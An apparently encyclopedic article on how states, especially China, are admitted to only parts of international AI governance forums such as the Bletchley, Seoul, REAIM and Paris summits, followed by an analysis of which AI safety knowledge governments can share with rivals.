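# Partial participation of states in international AI governance forums

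## What partial participation is and where it occurs

Partial participation means admitting a state to some sessions, texts or working bodies of an international forum but not others. The standard example in AI governance is from November 2023, when the British government invited China to an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England but did not include it in one of the sessions, on testing AI models. Governments have since set up many more AI forums, from military summits to supply-chain alliances, but only a few include both the United States and China.

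The Bletchley summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such systems, whether through misuse or loss of control, and called many of the risks "inherently international in nature". A government that believes this has a reason to talk to any state able to build frontier AI, especially one it considers careless or hostile, because the damage from an accident or an attack would cross borders. But officials who test a model together learn how to draw out its abilities and where its safeguards fail, and a rival able to build frontier AI could use that knowledge. A government may therefore want to include a state in discussions but avoid working with it, in both cases because it considers that state dangerous.

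A host can split the agenda by inviting a rival state to risk talks but reserving technical collaboration for "like-minded" states, the diplomatic phrase for governments it regards as political partners. Risk talks cover shared dangers and do not require participants to exchange technology or test models together. Technical collaboration is joint work on testing, research, development or supply, in which participants learn things of practical value.

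Trust is a state's estimate of how likely another state is to keep its word when it could gain by breaking it. States usually exclude a rival from technical work because they have little trust in it, and exclusion may lower the rival's trust in turn. Legitimacy is the belief among states or publics that a body has the right to make its decisions. A few partners may quickly agree on a standard for testing AI that other governments then see no reason to adopt. Diplomats call a state a rule-taker if others expect it to follow rules it had no part in writing.

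### A ladder of participation

Participation comes in degrees: being informed, attending, signing, helping to draft and, at the top, sharing in technical work.

At the lowest level of partial participation, a state only hears what the participants have decided or found. For example, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the Bletchley testing session, records that the governments in the session planned to share their evaluation results, when they could do so safely, with other countries where a frontier model would be deployed. Those countries would receive the results without having a say in the testing.

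A state can take part in a forum's discussions without signing the resulting statement. China attended the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, the successor to the Bletchley summit, in person and joined the talks on AI safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. It is not listed among the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement along with the European Union. A state can also sign without having attended. New Zealand was not represented at Bletchley but joined the declaration almost a year later.

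States usually influence an agreement more by helping to draft it than by signing it, because the drafters settle much of the content before the delegations arrive. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the Netherlands prepared and negotiated the text of the first summit on military AI before it opened, and that South Korea drafted the text of the next one after consulting other governments. States can also help to draft an agreement without being members of the body that produces it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, let the United States, Japan, Canada and several other non-members help to draft its convention on AI. It even held the most sensitive stage of the negotiation in private because the United States did not want states' positions made public.

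At the highest level of participation, states exchange things that are useful in themselves. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, has an annex that mentions information about models' capabilities and limitations, the joint creation of evaluations and data sets, and shared technical resources. Ten countries and the EU agreed to it. They also announced a plan for a network, which took shape in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's institute, AISI. The members include the United States but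 not China.

A state can participate at different levels within one forum. At Bletchley, China signed the declaration but was not included in the testing session. It could also contribute to a scientific report on AI safety, because the UK government arranged for an expert panel with representatives from participating countries to advise on the drafting. A state's level of participation can also rise over time. Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration, was absent from the testing statement, and now belongs to the International Network.

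### Exclusion, partial admission and refusal

When a state's name is missing from a text, the cause may lie with the host or with the state itself.

A host may exclude a state from a whole event or admit it to only part of one. DW reported that the organisers of the September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Britain admitted China to only part of the Bletchley summit, where 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but only ten countries and the EU endorsed the statement on testing. Natorski classifies AI forums by whether their membership is open or closed, and counts the AI summits as open. But the Bletchley summit included a closed session, so classifying whole forums this way misses partial admission.

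Refusal is different because the state could have signed and chose not to. China refused to sign at the Seoul summit, to which Russia was not invited.

A host can end an exclusion by sending an invitation, but it can respond to a refusal only by rewriting the text or waiting for the other government to change its mind. A refusal also shows other governments roughly where a state's objections begin, whereas nobody found out what, if anything, Russia would have signed in Seoul. Natorski records that Russia, along with Iran, North Korea and Belarus, has consistently opposed resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly, and that Russia and Iran tried to obstruct the negotiation of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Yet Russia evidently does not oppose every text on AI, since it is on the list of endorsers in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*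 (2026), a text built largely around voluntary and non-binding initiatives.

Some cases are hard to classify. A government may decline to sign a text because others wrote it, so that its refusal is partly a response to being excluded from the drafting. The British account of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 does not explain why China did not sign, so it is unclear whether China declined or the hosts never expected it to sign.

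### The military AI summits

The clearest record of states switching between signing and refusing comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), an initiative of the Netherlands and South Korea. About 80 countries sent delegations to the 2023 summit in The Hague. The United States and China both endorsed its "call to action", which was not legally binding. *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (The Korea Times, 2024) reports that Russia was not invited to that summit or to the next one, in Seoul.

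The Seoul text, the "Blueprint for Action", went further. Its supporters agreed that humans remain responsible and accountable for military AI, that its use must comply with international law, and that people must stay appropriately involved in decisions on the use of force. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the number of supporting states at 61 in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) put the number attending at 96. The United States signed, but China, India and Israel did not.

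The foundation offers two explanations for China's decision. Some observers suspect that Beijing wanted to remain free to adopt military AI as fast as the United States does. The foundation also thinks that China prefers United Nations frameworks to ones it sees as dominated by the West, and notes that at the ministers' roundtable China cited its own Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The Blueprint was not binding, so the first explanation seems weak on its own. The second at least fits what China said at the roundtable, although a government may cite its own initiative simply because that is easier than stating an objection.

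The hosts accepted that some states had not signed. "We will never have the whole world on board," the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute warned that many countries might not engage at all if the process went "too fast, too soon".

His warning would explain why both powers endorsed a modest text in 2023 but China did not endorse a more concrete one in 2024. It explains less well why both declined to endorse the text of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, compares that text with the advice of the expert commission that the first summit had created. The text included only two of the commission's five core recommendations. The missing ones included a binding agreement on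 human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a permanent mechanism for dialogue. Although the text demanded less than the commission had advised, only 40 of the 85 states attending had endorsed it by late February, about 47 per cent, against 64 per cent in Seoul.

Politics outside the summit probably played a part. Waldersee (2026) reported from the summit for Reuters, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS also mentions a delay of several months, during which governments seemed to lose interest. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has since grown by five names to 45.

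### The Paris statement of 2025

Western governments also decline to sign summit statements, including governments that have themselves decided whom to admit to a summit. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people. The Paris summit ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) contains 58 countries, including China and India, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom are not on it.

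The two governments gave different reasons. A British spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. The United States reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Natorski attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable", which fits the American case better than the British one.

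Not everyone believed the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with, and Downing Street had to deny that it was following Washington. A government's stated reasons for refusing to sign are only limited evidence of its motives. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so its participation was partial, much as China's had been at Bletchley, although Britain chose which text to stay out of.

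### The main forums from 2023 to 2026

The table covers summit texts and standing groups. Most of the counts come from governments' own lists. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* provides the counts for three recent additions: Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI and supply chains; the AI Opportunity Statement, a broader American text; and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hosts. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories of the newest text, the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

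Signatory counts tend to rise as more states sign, and some agreements also require approval after signature. In November 2026, China became the first of the World AI Cooperation Organization's 38 founding members to approve its agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

| Forum or text | Date | Members or signatories | United States | China | Source of count |
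|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague | 2023 | More than 50 countries | Yes | Yes | RSIS |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Yes | Yes | UK government |
| Bletchley testing statement | Nov 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | UK government |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Australia's Department of Industry |
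| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No (attended) | Australia's Department of Industry |
| REAIM, Seoul | Sept 2024 | 61 countries | Yes | No (declined) | South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| International Network | Nov 2024 | 10 members, including the EU | Yes | No | AISI |
| Paris statement | Feb 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No (declined) | Yes | Prime Minister of Canada |
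| Pax Silica | Dec 2025 | 7 founders, later 25 signatories | Yes | No | The Next Web |
| REAIM, A Coruña | Feb 2026 | 45 countries | No (declined) | No (declined) | Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| New Delhi declaration | Feb 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Embassy of India in Belgrade |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 countries | Yes (sponsor) | No | The Next Web |
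| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 countries, later 38 | No | Yes | The Next Web |
| San Francisco Declaration | Nov 2026 | 10 countries | Yes | No | Combs |

The United Nations held the first meeting of its own dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. The Next Web says the UN offers a neutral venue, at least in theory.

The United States and China appear together in three of the fourteen rows: The Hague, Bletchley and New Delhi. All three texts are general, and none commits its signatories to test models together or to supply one another with technology. The groups that do plan to share tests, secure supplies or protect sensitive technology include the United States but not China. General wording has not always been enough to secure both countries' endorsement. The United States did not endorse the Paris statement, which was as general as the other three, and neither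 country endorsed the A Coruña text.

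## How China was admitted to part of the Bletchley and Seoul summits

British ministers spent the summer and autumn of 2023 deciding whether to invite China to the Bletchley summit and, after inviting it, how much of the summit to open to it. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, limited China's participation in much the same way.

### How Britain drew up the guest list

By July 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, faced public calls to invite China, The National reported in *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023). His government had at first suggested that it would invite only "like-minded" governments, according to Air Street Press, an investor's blog that argued against inviting China. The press then reported that China would attend "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines, despite objections from the European Union, the United States and Japan.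 In August, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times presented the dispute with Japan as a sign of division in the G7 group of large industrial democracies, in *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023).

At the end of August James Cleverly became the first British foreign secretary in five years to visit China. Within weeks it emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. The researcher insisted that he was innocent. *China invited to Rishi Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023) counts the arrest among the security rows that had strained relations with Beijing. According to Global Times, the Guardian reported in September that Sunak was considering excluding Chinese officials from half the summit because of spying. Britain had not yet confirmed that China was invited when the Chinese press began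 objecting to partial participation. Qin An of the China Society of Police Law told Global Times that the "like-minded" countries were forming a "small circle" of American allies. On 18 September China Daily published *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023).

Heren (2023) reported in *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* that Cleverly confirmed the invitation the next day. Cleverly argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from the risks of AI if it excluded a leading AI nation. Hughes reported that Sunak's representatives were still working with China and other countries to settle the "precise nature" of their participation.

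That same day an MP asked the government how it thought the invitation might affect national security. The reply of 17 October, in UK Parliament's *China* (2023), did not describe any assessment of those effects. It repeated Cleverly's argument almost word for word and set out a policy on China of protecting British institutions, aligning with partners and engaging "where it is in the UK's national interest". Under that policy, the government could invite China to a summit and still reserve a session for its partners.

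The UK government had already published an outline of such a summit in *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023), dated 16 October. The first day would consist of a plenary and roundtables. On the second day, Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her international counterparts. The programme did not name the governments in the small group.

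On 26 October the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that China had accepted the invitation (*China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, LBC, 2023). Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had already asked him to rescind it in a letter she shared on X (*'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*, City A.M.). *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quotes her warning that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control". She also thought nobody could reasonably expect China to keep to anything it agreed at such a summit. Another former Conservative leader, Iain Duncan Smith, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement".

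In a speech the same day, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers. But Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would attend only the first day, because the second was for like-minded countries.

China's attendance remained in doubt almost until the summit opened. The United States had tightened controls on advanced chip exports to China on 17 October, and two days before the opening, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw. The US ambassador in London, Jane Hartley, distanced Washington from the invitation, telling Reuters, "This is the UK invitation, this is not the US," in a report carried by NDTV.

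### The case for inviting China and the case against

The most developed argument for inviting China concerned timing. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a report on a workshop held by the Centre for the Governance of AI, records that several participants saw the summit as a possibly unique and fleeting chance to bring China into global AI governance. They argued that other venues, such as the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, would probably exclude it. China's AI policy might be open to influence only for a while, and China would be more likely to reject principles that Western states had begun to write without it. One participant opposed an invitation.

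Other supporters thought China had something to offer. Huw Roberts of the Oxford Internet Institute believed its experience would be valuable to the summit because it was ahead of Britain and the United States in regulating AI, according to Air Street Press, which was hostile to China's attendance. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the House of Commons defence committee, compared AI to nuclear power and argued that the dangers would develop wherever a country stayed outside the rules. Chatham House argued that China's presence would also serve Britain's interests, helping it claim a leading role in AI governance when several G7 leaders looked likely to stay away.

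Before the guest list was settled, Bradford (2023) wrote that whether to invite China was the biggest decision facing British officials. The alternative was a more exclusive gathering of the G7 and other liberal democracies. Air Street Press preferred that alternative for three reasons. It argued that China's AI rules served political control more than safety. It also argued that China had tried to use international bodies for its own ends, for instance by telling company delegates at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telecoms standards, to obstruct study groups until they accepted Chinese proposals. Finally, it thought it reckless to include an adversary with clear aims when the democracies had not yet agreed on what they wanted to govern.

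These objections apply more strongly to some kinds of participation than others. Truss doubted that China would keep its promises. That matters a lot for a treaty but much less for the Bletchley Declaration, which contains hardly any promises specific enough to break. The complaint about the telecoms agency is a reason not to let China help write technical standards, but a host could fully accept that complaint and still want China to take part in a discussion about loss of control of AI.

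Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on China, took a similar position. He told The Independent that the invitation was "broadly good news", but conceded that China might "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing". A closed session on testing would at least limit what China could see.

### Two days and three agreements

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, at the opening plenary on the first day, 1 November. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from a Chinese organisation that attended the summit, Wu called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more say in governing it. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, heard signs of friction in the speech. He told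 Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that Wu had defended the open release of AI models and had alluded to the American chip controls by asserting every nation's right to develop AI.

Chinese organisations outside the government also attended. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. Four of the first day's eight roundtables dealt with risks: misuse, sudden advances, loss of control and effects on society. The other four dealt with remedies, including how developers should assess their models and set thresholds for risk.

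The declaration that the UK government published that day also mentions testing. Its passage on the signatories' "respective" policies lists evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing among the things countries should develop, and it allows approaches to differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A government could sign it and still test models on its own, or not test them at all.

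In the UK government's testing statement of 2 November, by contrast, governments planned to work together by developing shared methods and, in due course, shared standards, lending one another staff and arranging joint research. Ten companies joined the ten countries and the EU: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All ten companies were American or European. Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit but were not among them.

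Of the 28 countries that agreed to the declaration, 18 do not appear in the testing statement, including China, India, Israel, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Ukraine. The ten that do are the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The statement refers to future work with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and China met only the second condition. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) attributes the plan partly to the participants' "existing close partnership".

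China was still party to an agreement on the second day, 2 November, when all the countries represented agreed to support the scientific report on AI safety. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the report to summarising existing research and ruled out policy recommendations. Britain had therefore divided the work by subject as well as by day. Sunak had hinted at this division in his speech of 26 October, when he proposed a "truly global" panel nominated by everyone attending but spoke of making systems safe before release in collaboration with "partners".

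### The reasons ministers gave

Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, gave the fullest explanation. In an interview for City A.M.'s *UK minister: Include China in AI summit for 'safety of species'*, he said Britain had to discuss safety with China but would not want to share innovation "with anybody but our allies". He also thought it would be unsafe for China to have one method of ensuring safety and the rest of the world another.

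Camrose's distinction does not match what happened. The session without China was about safety, and its participants set out to develop common testing methods, which could leave the rest of the world with a method separate from China's. His rule might still hold if testing frontier models counts as knowledge of how to build them, but he did not make that argument.

Dowden was vaguer but proved more accurate. On the first day of the summit, he told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries were working together in some sessions and that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" these, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. He did not explain why.

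Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, used the same vocabulary at the close of the summit. He said the declaration proved wrong both those who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never agree to anything, then announced the testing plan as an agreement between "like-minded governments and AI companies". Reuters reported that when a journalist asked why China had been missing on the final day, he avoided the question and said he had achieved the outcome he wanted.

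### Where Wu Zhaohui was on the second day

A day after the summit, China's science ministry told Reuters that Wu had also been at Bletchley on 2 November and had attended a ministerial meeting. Britain had not listed China among that day's "like-minded" participants, and Wu did not take part in the official handshakes or appear in the group photograph. Asked why, the ministry referred Reuters to the British organisers, and a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries.

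The simplest way to reconcile the two accounts is that Wu attended a different meeting from Sunak's. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, confirms that the summit had separate levels for leaders and ministers. Sunak's sessions were small. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN were expected to attend the first in person, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining online. The second, with the companies, was to cover testing.

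Other ministers chaired roundtables that day, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) gives their subjects but not who attended. One of Donelan's roundtables discussed nominations to the science report's advisory panel, which concerned China as much as any other participant. Horsfall also writes, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, that Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to one meeting on safety and security risks. These sources don't show which meetings Wu attended, but they make the Reuters headline, which puts China in the leaders' meeting, look doubtful.

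Reuters reported several possible reasons for Wu's absence from the public events. One was Dowden's remark about like-minded countries. Another was that Britain wanted to show a united front and China did not back the testing agreement. A third was protocol, since Wu was junior to the other participants in a meeting that included the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the president of the European Commission.

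Protocol could explain the photograph, but it is a poor explanation for the missing endorsement, because a vice-minister had been senior enough to represent China when it agreed to the declaration the day before. Forrest and Devlin had reported a week earlier that the second day was for like-minded countries, which makes it less likely that Britain left China out because China would not back the agreement. China may well have disliked the testing plan, but the British had apparently planned the session without China.

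Official lists are also an imperfect guide to who was present. New Zealand is on the list of confirmed attendees and the list published by Japan's ministry, but not on the declaration's list of countries represented. Mexico appears in the statement on the science report but not in the declaration.

### Seoul in May 2024

The leaders' session of the Seoul summit, on 21 May, had the same participants as the Bletchley testing group. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) calls the group's earlier meeting the "Bletchley Leaders' Session" and bases its cooperation on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". The accompanying Seoul Declaration, as published by Australia's Department of Industry, called for cooperation to promote "democratic values", a phrase that does not appear in the declaration China signed at Bletchley.

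In Seoul, China took part only in the ministers' session on 22 May. One think-tank account mistakenly describes Chinese representatives as signing the resulting statement. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens by naming the governments that adopted it, and the names match the UK government's published list, which does not include China. The totals may have caused some confusion. Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* counted 28 participating countries in Seoul, the same number as for Bletchley, but the Seoul figure includes the EU.

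Seoul, like Bletchley, separated a small leaders' group from a wider meeting. China joined the wider agreement at Bletchley but neither agreement in Seoul. This may mean less than it seems to, because the list of signatories changed in other ways too. Brazil and Ireland also signed at Bletchley but are missing from the ministers' statement in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand are new to it.

### What the record shows about motive

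Ministers said they wanted "like-minded" participants in the testing session, but the term does not explain why. Security is the obvious reason, and Camrose came closest to giving it. Pressure from allies is also plausible, because Brussels, Washington and Tokyo reportedly objected to China's invitation, and a session reserved for partners would have made it easier for them to accept. Pressure from Sunak's own party is plausible too. Gill thought afterwards, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, that Sunak had ridden out the controversy that China's attendance could have caused, and keeping China away from his sessions and photographs can only have helped. No minister acknowledged either pressure as a reason.

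The testing group also excluded 17 other countries, including the Netherlands and Ukraine, which nobody in London regarded as threats to be kept away from safety tests. This suggests a more ordinary motive. Sunak wanted a small meeting with the companies that had already given Britain access to their models, and he invited mostly G7 countries. Those criteria would have left China out even if relations had been good. However, Dowden was speaking about China in particular when he discussed what was appropriate, so the size of the meeting cannot fully explain China's exclusion.

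It is less clear whether anyone offered China the testing statement. Reuters wrote that China "did not agree to the proposal", which sounds like a refusal but could also mean that nobody asked China to sign. The Chinese ministry declined to say why China did not agree. Dowden's remark, made the day before the statement appeared, suggests that Britain did not ask China to sign it.

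## What governments will share with a rival and what they hold back

British ministers never explained in detail why testing AI models alongside China would have been dangerous. The usual argument is that knowledge about making AI safe can also help a rival build stronger systems. A government has to weigh that risk against the harm that an accident in the rival's AI could cause beyond the rival's borders. The balance depends on what the government would share.

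### How safety knowledge can help a rival

Some safety methods also make models more useful to whoever controls them. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers that get better ratings. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, points out that a developer can use the method to instil respect for freedom and equality or, just as well, the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. A test that measures how well a model assists with cyberattacks could also help train it to assist with them. Research into the inner workings of models, mainly meant to show whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These are especially valuable to developers short of advanced chips, such as Chinese companies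 subject to American export controls.

A government that shares its test results would also show a rival how capable its companies' models are. Some joint research would reveal secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure. Researchers doing this work might need to know that infrastructure in detail, and a rival taking part would learn about it too.

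Owners may also take more risks with a safer system. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can let people drive faster. If China's armed forces found AI easier to control, they might put it into weapons while it was still unreliable and so set off a crisis.

RAND favours some engagement with China because autonomous weapons, or AI embedded in the world economy, could fail dangerously. It recommends discussing how to manage risks and report incidents, but being much more careful about discussing technical methods.

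### A rule for sharing

A government can combine these considerations by sharing an item if B > p × C, where B is the benefit to the government of having a safer rival, p is the probability that the item leaks in a harmful way, and C is the damage that leak would do. A leak here includes the rival using the item to build stronger systems.

The numbers in the table are illustrative. In this example, a serious accident involving the rival's AI would cause the sharing government 1,000 units of harm, so lowering the probability of such an accident by one percentage point is worth 10 units.

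| Item (illustrative numbers) | Fall in probability of an accident | B | p | C | p × C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | 1 point | 10 | 5% | 20 | 1 | Share |
| Evaluation method | 2 points | 20 | 30% | 100 | 30 | Withhold |
| Detailed model internals | 3 points | 30 | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | Withhold |

An incident notice is a short warning that a system has failed in a certain way. The United States and China agreed on a channel for such messages in 2026. A notice contains little that a rival could build on. The evaluation method in the table is a full procedure for finding out how dangerous a model is, including techniques for drawing out its best performance. Sharing it would improve the rival's safety more than sharing a notice would, but the expected harm from leakage is greater than the benefit. Model internals include the weights (the learned numbers that determine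 a model's behaviour) and details of its design and training, so a rival that received all of them would in effect have the model.

Dividing B by C gives the highest probability of leakage at which sharing is still worthwhile: 50 per cent for the notice, 20 per cent for the evaluation method and 3 per cent for the internals. A government could misjudge the probability badly and make the right decision about the notice or the internals. The decision about the evaluation method is much more sensitive to that estimate, but the government could change the result by leaving out the techniques for drawing out performance. The benefit might fall to 15, but if the probability of leakage fell to 10 per cent, the expected loss would be 10 and sharing would make sense.

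The estimate of B has to allow for the seatbelt problem, in which a safety method leads the rival to use AI in more dangerous settings. That would shrink B, and if B became negative, the government should withhold the method however small the risk of leakage.

The rival might also soon discover the method on its own. RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers would probably work out most of what American researchers know, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if progress speeds up. This argument addresses only what a government loses by sharing. If it shares something that its rival would have found six months later, it loses six months of advantage but gains six months in which the rival is safer. Faster progress could increase both the loss and the gain.

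The rule also leaves out what the government receives in return, so a government that followed it would undervalue exchanges from which it could learn. RAND notes that all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting, so American officials designing a reporting scheme could learn from China's experience.

### The areas of AI safety in which rivals could cooperate

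Bucknall and 21 colleagues examined four areas of technical work on AI safety in which governments or experts have started or proposed international cooperation. Their broad definition of cooperation includes both parallel efforts towards a common goal, such as the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit, and joint activity, such as the tests that the American and British AI safety institutes ran on OpenAI's o1 model.

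They judged each area by four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival in particular catch up, or expose other sensitive information. It might also give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden weakness in shared software that the partner could exploit later.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
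|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest thing for rival governments to share. These are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and drafting them mostly means writing down what all the parties already know. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to promote their own interests.

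Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer says it used to train a model. The parties can agree beforehand on what they will check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspections inside a data centre could reveal more, since inspectors might see the security systems as well as the chips they came to count.

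Evaluations are riskier to share because techniques that reveal the full extent of a model's abilities may also improve them. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in testing, but it also made models much better at many tasks, and some developers have built the instruction into their products. Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster for safety research, is risky because a partner could use it for something else.

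The group concludes that verification and protocols may suit rivals best, but does not recommend that they avoid the other two. None of its ratings is higher than moderate.

The study covers only the risk side of the sharing rule, because Bucknall and colleagues deliberately did not examine the benefits of cooperating in each area. Protocols could therefore be the safest thing to share and also do the least good. The researchers do not claim that their lists of areas and risks are complete. The ratings are their own judgements, and each one covers a wide range of work. Evaluations, for example, include joint tests for false or biased answers, which would give away little, and joint tests for help with biological weapons, which could require secret knowledge. None of the researchers lists a Chinese affiliation, so the ratings may also miss risks that worry Beijing more than Washington or London.

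### Locks for nuclear weapons

Governments have faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) covers technical cooperation between states and the transfer of nuclear safety and security technology. Bucknall and colleagues draw on it for the history of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon.

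In the early 1960s the United States explained the basics of these locks to the Soviet Union. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. In the sharing rule, p was small and B was very large, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities.

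The United States refused to help China with permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Harold Agnew, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited China's test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s as a private citizen. According to Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Agnew's hosts asked for help with the links and he passed the request on to Washington. Department of Energy officials said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues suspected that Russia might have helped China instead. If they were right, the refusal did not keep the technology from China, and the United States lost a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

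American officials also decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan. RAND reports that they feared the seatbelt effect, in which better control over its weapons might lead Pakistan to keep them closer to ready for launch, raising the overall risk.

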